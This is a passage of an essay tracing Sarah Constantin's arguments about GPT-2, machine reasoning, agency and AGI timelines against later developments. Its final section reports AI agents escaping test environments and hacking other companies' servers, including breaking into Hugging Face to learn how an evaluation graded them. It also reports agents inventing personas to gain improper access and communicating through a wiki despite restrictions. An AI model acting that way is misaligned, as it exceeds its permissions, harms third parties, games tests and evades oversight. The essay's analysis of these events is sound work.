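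Constantin claimed that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test "against humans on autopilot." In that test, people try to tell a machine from a human by its words. Some of her acquaintances found nothing wrong with GPT-2's samples even when asked to look for flaws, and she caught herself doing the same. A sample about Spanish history interested her and she found it absurd, but one about video games bored her and seemed unobjectionable.

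Constantin claimed that GPT-2 fitted the distinction she had drawn in 2017 between effortless pattern recognition, which machine learning could do, and explicit reasoning, which it generally could not. The samples support this claim much less well than her claim about readers, because they show what one model got wrong in 2019 but can't show what a larger or differently trained model would do.

She used "Better Babblers", a post by the economist Robin Hanson, to compare people with machines. After eighteen years of grading essays, Hanson thought the median student mostly learned "low order correlations", such as which words tend to go together. When the right answer to an exam question differed from the one these associations suggested, most students got it wrong. He used "babbling" for talk that relies mainly on such associations, and he heard it in small talk, inspirational lectures and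 pundits' remarks on quantum mechanics. If he was right, a machine could imitate much of human speech without understanding it. Constantin went further in the comments, where she wrote that unfocused people were probably "doing something very similar to a bot." Her evidence is too weak to support that claim, because a skimmer who misses the extra horns has failed to check the text, which reveals little about how that person thinks or writes.

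In a world full of bots, Constantin recommended that readers "default to null," treating any passage they don't understand as if they had never read it. Many people instead assume that such a passage is true and that they have missed something, which she called "default to humility."

### Objections and later readers

Readers objected most to her claim that casual conversation does not reveal intelligence. Constantin had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple mathematical problem. Those who could had seemed no brighter than the rest. One reader was shocked, and said they had always been able to rank new acquaintances quickly. They remembered school placement tests confirming their impressions, but allowed that their memory might be selective. Constantin conceded that she had probably overestimated how universal her experience was.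 She suspected that such people asked probing questions, whereas she avoided challenging anyone when she was trying to be friendly. The concession limits her claim to conversations without probing questions, which are the ones that resemble skimming.

Another reader objected to her using mathematics as the measure, arguing that most people treat it as a separate skill and think deeply but informally about everything else. Constantin answered that she meant basic arithmetic, such as adding fractions, and maintained that arithmetic and following a chain of argument were central to what distinguishes humans from other mammals.

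*Skynet Today*, a publication about AI, reprinted Constantin's essay in September 2019 with a note that it applied equally to the larger versions of GPT-2. LessWrong had already featured her "Distinctions" post for its ideas about the path to AGI. Later, a commenter on Scott Alexander's newer blog called "Strong AI Isn't Here Yet" their favourite argument that current methods would not scale to transformative AI. Another reader recommended the GPT-2 essay alongside Hanson's in a discussion of how much economically useful work is babbling. Someone replying asked whether babbling can also weed out its own bad ideas, and judged from recent reasoning models that it can.

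### Reasoning models and mathematical proof

Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct answers, which addresses much of Constantin's objection to the program that answered questions about scenes. The model has to find steps that work, because the reward doesn't supply them. Its training text already contains a great deal of human reasoning, but people learn from written reasoning too.

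Mathematics gives the clearest evidence, because a computer can check every inference. The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any n stays within roughly the square root of n of a simple estimate. It is a "for all" statement, the kind Constantin thought researchers did not know how to make networks learn. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and several separate programs had checked the reasoning. GPT-2 could not keep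 the number of a unicorn's horns the same from one sentence to the next, whereas a proof passes these checks only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps.

The AI critic Gary Marcus argues that the proof needed months of guidance from Alpöge and that current AI could not have found it alone (Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*).

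In a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit. He had planned to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him with tens of steps that left him in awe.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt, so expert steering explains less about them. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to solve optimisation problems even approximately. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes the proof as inventing a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the standard ones. The code is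 a new mathematical object, and the proof establishes general statements about it. It is hard to see how a system limited to percepts could produce such a thing. Moshkovitz also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and unexplained references to earlier work. A reader who judged by style would misjudge both this paper, whose proof is valid, and GPT-2's samples, which read smoothly but contradicted themselves.

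These results refute Constantin's view that people would have to understand how concepts work before they could train a machine to reason with them, since nobody gave Claude a theory of concepts. Her argument that machines could not reason systematically because they lacked awareness also fails, because Claude either does so without awareness or has some.

Her prediction that strong AI would need a breakthrough has held up better, partly because it was easy to satisfy. She counted new network designs as minor breakthroughs, and the Transformer, which appeared a few months after her February post, was one. The distinction between quick and deliberate thinking also remains useful, since models solve harder problems when they work in steps. But both modes run on the same kind of network, so the distinction does not mark a limit of machine learning.

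The evidence on generality is less complete. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, cautions that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding is consistent with this.

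"Default to null" needs an exception for machine-checked proofs. A Lean check gives people a reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis even if they cannot follow any of the proof. Constantin's caution still makes sense without such a check. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by November, several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retracting, while none with them had. Believing a theorem is different from understanding why it is true. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want proofs whose ideas they can grasp and share. Aaronson expects mathematicians to spend years reconstructing the ideas in the Riemann proof.

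## What was her 2023 case for long timelines, and why did she withdraw it?

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Constantin published "Why I Am Not an AI Doomer" in *Rough Diamonds*. A "doomer" is someone who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. She agreed with the doomers that aligning an AI (making it pursue the goals its makers intend) is hard, but thought the danger was much further away. A LessWrong post announcing the essay, *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, gives her expected timeline to "agentic AGI" as more than ten years.

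Constantin thought an AI would have to be "agentic" to threaten humanity, meaning that it would pursue goals in the world by reasoning about the consequences of its actions. Agency required a model of the world, an understanding of causes, and goals that survive a change in the system's own concepts. She argued that mainstream research was supplying none of these. In 2017 and 2019 she had doubted that machine learning could reason. Agency was a more demanding test, since a program could prove theorems without pursuing any goal in the world.

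### World models and causes

Constantin illustrated the first requirement with a person repairing a gadget. The person tries all the usual tricks on autopilot and gets nowhere, then has a "moment of clarity" and sees that one part goes behind another, so the front has to be unscrewed first. She thought this was different in kind from trial and error, because the person has an internal picture of how the parts fit together and can use it to predict what will happen before touching anything.

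One LessWrong reader agreed that AGI would need a world model but doubted that anyone could tell when a system had acquired one, because nobody can detect one by inspecting the billions of numbers inside a network. The reader concluded that people should act as if AGI might be near, like someone walking towards a cliff in the dark. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near, so it doesn't count against Constantin's estimate.

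Some people who share her scepticism have since dropped this step of her argument. A 2025 essay on the blog The Deep Dish argues that AGI is not near and borrows her gadget example, but it accepts that language models "had to reverse-engineer causality and world models" to keep getting better at predicting text. Its evidence is that the models solve problems that were not in their training data.

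The second requirement, causal reasoning, is about what would happen if the agent did one thing instead of another. Observation alone often can't show this. Suppose it is windy half the time, and trees sway whenever it is windy and only then. A system that only watches will learn that wind is certain when trees sway, or P(wind | sway) = 1. That is consistent both with wind moving trees and with trees making wind. But if the system shakes the trees itself, on days chosen at random, it will find wind only half the time, or P(wind | do(sway)) = 0.5. An agent deciding how to act needs this second probability, in which "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks something the agent brings about rather than observes.

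The example of the wind and the trees comes from the LessWrong discussion of the essay. One reader had asked whether even humans grasp causation innately, given how hard it is to explain how it differs from correlation. Others replied that people handle causation well in practice and only struggle to state the principle, as they can catch a ball without solving the equations for its flight. The first reader then cited the baseball player Mark Teixeira, who wore mismatched socks because he had once played better in them. The requirement may be weaker than it sounds, since people like Teixeira pursue goals very effectively while holding some false beliefs about causes.

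A machine could learn about causes by acting through a robot, but Constantin expected little investment in robotics. A reader who agreed with her about robots suggested video games instead. A program playing a game can act, observe the result and try again, millions of times if necessary, and researchers had already trained AI systems this way on multiplayer games. The data would only get cheaper to produce. This is a strong reply on the supply of data, but it leaves open whether causal knowledge learned in a game would be useful outside it, a question close to Constantin's third requirement.

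### Goals that survive new concepts

Constantin's example was a chess engine trained on only one format for representing the game. It generally couldn't use its knowledge in another format, although a person can recognize the same game in a list of moves and a photograph of the board. An agent in the real world faces a harder version of this problem, because it will sometimes discover that its concepts were wrong, and its goal must still mean something afterwards. Someone who wants to keep a house warm still wants this after learning that heat is the motion of molecules and not the fluid chemists once thought it was. Constantin was applying to goals a similar point she had made in 2017 about categories that might not survive a change in image resolution.

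A LessWrong reader objected that engineers can easily connect a chess program to a vision network and have it play from pictures. Another replied that this makes two systems with some code to translate between them, and that the chess engine still can't read an image. The second reader was right about the example, because a person has done the translating. But the first reader had also mentioned programs that translate between two languages without having seen direct translations between them. Those programs have to find the correspondence themselves, so they are better evidence against Constantin.

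A third reader compared specialised models to parts of a brain. A single neuron has no goals about the outside world either, but the whole brain does. So a system built from several models may not have the same limits as a single model, although the analogy doesn't explain where such a system would get its goals.

Constantin concluded that nobody knew how to "build machines that can pursue goals coherently and persistently." One critic thought she was generalising from language models and had missed progress elsewhere. Another reader argued that agency might already be latent in a model and appear when a prompt called for it, since ChatGPT behaved a little like an agent when asked to make a plan. Someone defending Constantin replied that a model without agency will fail at any task that requires it. The reader who had argued for latent agency then conceded that current systems probably lacked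 it, and applied the argument to future systems instead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in The Deep Dish, gives a reason to expect latent agency. A system that predicts text has to simulate the world the text describes, and that world is full of beings pursuing goals. So at some level of ability, the system should be able to imitate one.

### The "maverick dreamers"

Constantin also thought most AI researchers would not look for the missing ideas, because the profession rewarded them for quick, incremental improvements to neural networks. The ideas would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types" willing to spend years in obscurity. She found this hopeful because such people tend to publish their ideas, so somebody could find them, talk to each of them and persuade them not to work too hard at getting the world to notice. This would only work if people for and against AI stayed on friendly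 terms.

One LessWrong reader was saddened that Constantin had disputed that AGI was near but conceded that alignment was difficult. The reader thought she should have disputed the difficulty instead, because anyone who thought alignment was extremely hard should be very worried even if AGI was a long way off. A delay helps only if people use it. Constantin planned to use it by talking to a few dreamers, but that plan depended on there being only a few.

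Another reader doubted that there would be. This reader argued that even if the theory was missing in 2023, in fifteen years machine learning would be everywhere and the best researchers would be excited about AGI and working on these questions. Constantin came to a similar view about a year later.

### "Rethinking AI"

On 24 May 2024, Constantin published an update, *Rethinking AI*, in which she wrote that she no longer stood by the earlier essay "as it's written." The earlier essay had rested mostly on her doubt that machine learning was on track to acquire whatever makes human intelligence special, and she no longer had that doubt. She now thought the industry would "sooner-or-later" create minds as fully intelligent as human ones. She gave no date, so she had withdrawn her case for long timelines without arguing for short ones.

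Almost all her reasons were about money and people. She had expected AI-trained industrial robots to fail as a business. Training in simulation had a poor record, training in the real world was expensive, and a robot carrying its own AI chips could not compete on price with one that followed fixed instructions. Even ordinary robots were common only in car and electronics factories, and chatbots were an easier way to make money. Then Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Skild reportedly raised about $300 million for a general robotics model. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li was starting a company on spatial reasoning. Constantin felt "a little silly." She had predicted that nobody would pay to find out whether such robots work, and these sums were enough to refute that, though they don't show that the robots do work.

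She had also been wrong about the people who dreamed of AGI. In the 2010s she had seen a divide between them and working engineers. By 2024 Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, was involved in a company trying to build AGI, and Constantin mentioned OpenAI staff chanting "Feel the AGI". (She wrote that OpenAI's CEO led the chant, but press reports named its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.) Unconventional researchers could evidently get money and respect. She had also assumed that anyone insightful enough to get past the limits of existing methods would see that building a superintelligence was a terrible idea, but she had since met people who seemed to have the insight and wanted to build it anyway.

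She thought both mistakes came from a more general one. She had seen people as cliquish, narrow-minded and lazy, and could point to many valuable things that nobody did, such as building nuclear power widely or seriously attempting molecular nanotechnology. She still thought many individuals were like that, but she had overlooked the effect of selection. When there is a fortune to be made by building the most powerful technology, the groups that overcome these failings win.

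If each of 100 capable groups in a hypothetical field has a 2 percent chance of trying an unfashionable approach, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. A sceptic could therefore be right that nearly every group will ignore the approach but wrong to conclude that nobody will try it.

Selection makes it likely that somebody will try an idea, but the idea also has to work. Constantin also didn't fully explain her old examples. She allowed that "prohibition by force" can stop a lucrative technology, which explains some of the history of nuclear power, but no law forbids nanotechnology. Her example of a bold bet paying off was also poor. She praised Tesla for attempting self-driving with cameras alone, without lidar, which measures distance with lasers. She said Tesla had the most advanced autonomy on the market, though she admitted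 she no longer followed the industry closely. At the time, Tesla's system still needed a driver ready to take over, while Waymo's cars, which use lidar, were carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

Constantin changed her mind about whether somebody would supply what the models were missing, and she now expected that anyone with a halfway credible approach would get the chance to test it. She said little in the update about the three requirements themselves. She did not report evidence that a model could understand causes or keep a goal while its concepts changed, and she still rejected the idea that humans are basically big language models.

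Constantin did not become a doomer when she gave up her long timeline. She said she was still not worried on an emotional level, and her sympathies lay mostly with AI developers over activists who wanted regulation. But she no longer had a view on what would happen once AGI existed. Until recently she had thought such speculation close to theology. Now she wanted to know how likely it was that a non-human mind would have goals incompatible with human life, and whether an AI with one rigid goal would be too inflexible to get much done in the real world. She also wondered whether the market selects for friendly AI systems because it keeps the ones people want to use.

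### Physical experiments and drug testing

Constantin kept some of her doubts. She still held that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. Papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for an AI to invent hardware that works the first time, and she did not believe that a language model trained only on digital data would invent molecular nanotechnology. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not bear on this, because a computer can check a proof without interacting with the physical world.

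One reader of the update pointed to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI was flying in mock dogfights against human pilots, with a person on board who could take over. The X-62A does show AI acting skilfully in the physical world. But flight simulators can be very accurate because engineers have been measuring how aircraft fly for a century, and the developers still had to test the system in the air. Laboratory biology has nothing as reliable to base a simulation on.

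Constantin's one clearly testable prediction here was that no version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would replace in vitro experiments, which test a substance on cells or molecules outside a living body. Specifically, she predicted that no drug would enter clinical trials without an in vitro test before the animal tests. This is a very safe bet. In vitro tests are cheap compared with animal studies and human trials, and international guidelines already call for some of them, such as a check for mutations in bacteria, before most new drugs reach people. A company that trusted its software completely would probably still run them. The prediction could therefore come true even if AI took over most of drug design.

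Her broader point is also compatible with rapid progress. An AI that orders experiments and learns from the results is interacting with the physical world, as she said it must. Her argument implies that such an AI has to wait for cells to grow and parts to arrive, but not that it will fail.

### Agency in 2026

Constantin's last doubt was about agency. In 2024 she thought humans and other mammals sought goals in a special way that she did not fully understand. It might involve awareness of one's own existence, and an AI might need that before it could robustly protect itself or gather resources. She believed no current model had it. A reader compared language models to the part of the mind that can hold a conversation while half asleep, and expected superhuman AGI within five years of an algorithmic breakthrough in agency.

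The events of 2026 make this doubt much harder to hold in its original form. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, reached the internet and hacked other companies' servers (Harvard Gazette, *When AI goes rogue*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute then reported that agents in its security tests had invented online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe the most prominent case, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions.

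Breaking into a company to learn the grading criteria is agency by Constantin's 2023 definition, because it makes sense only as a step towards a better grade, and an agent has to work out that the step will help. METR's time horizons, which exceeded a working day by 2026, are further evidence that models can stick to a goal. The agents also had some understanding of their own situation, since they acted on the fact that someone was grading them.

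The incidents less clearly meet her stricter idea from 2024. They occurred in tests of hacking ability, so the developers had supplied both the goal and much of the skill, and an agent can pursue a good grade without pursuing its own survival. Observers disagree about how to interpret the incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan report that AI safety researchers have largely treated them as a crisis for alignment, and present their own view as a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community.

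The Deep Dish had made a stronger case against machine agency in 2025. It argued that even an amoeba is an agent, because it works to keep itself intact and its mistakes can destroy it. By this argument, a language model can only imitate wanting things, because it has no blood pressure or temperature to keep stable and loses nothing when it fails. This may be a good account of what living things have in common, but it is much less useful for judging danger, because the agents hacked Hugging Face's servers whether or not they had anything at stake.

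The incidents also bear on the LessWrong argument about latent agency. The reader who expected a demanding task to bring out goal-directed behaviour was closer to the truth than the one who expected the model simply to fail. But by 2026 developers were also training models with rewards for completing tasks, so the behaviour may not have been already latent in a text predictor. Developers had strong commercial reasons to train for it, as one would expect from Constantin's 2024 argument about selection.
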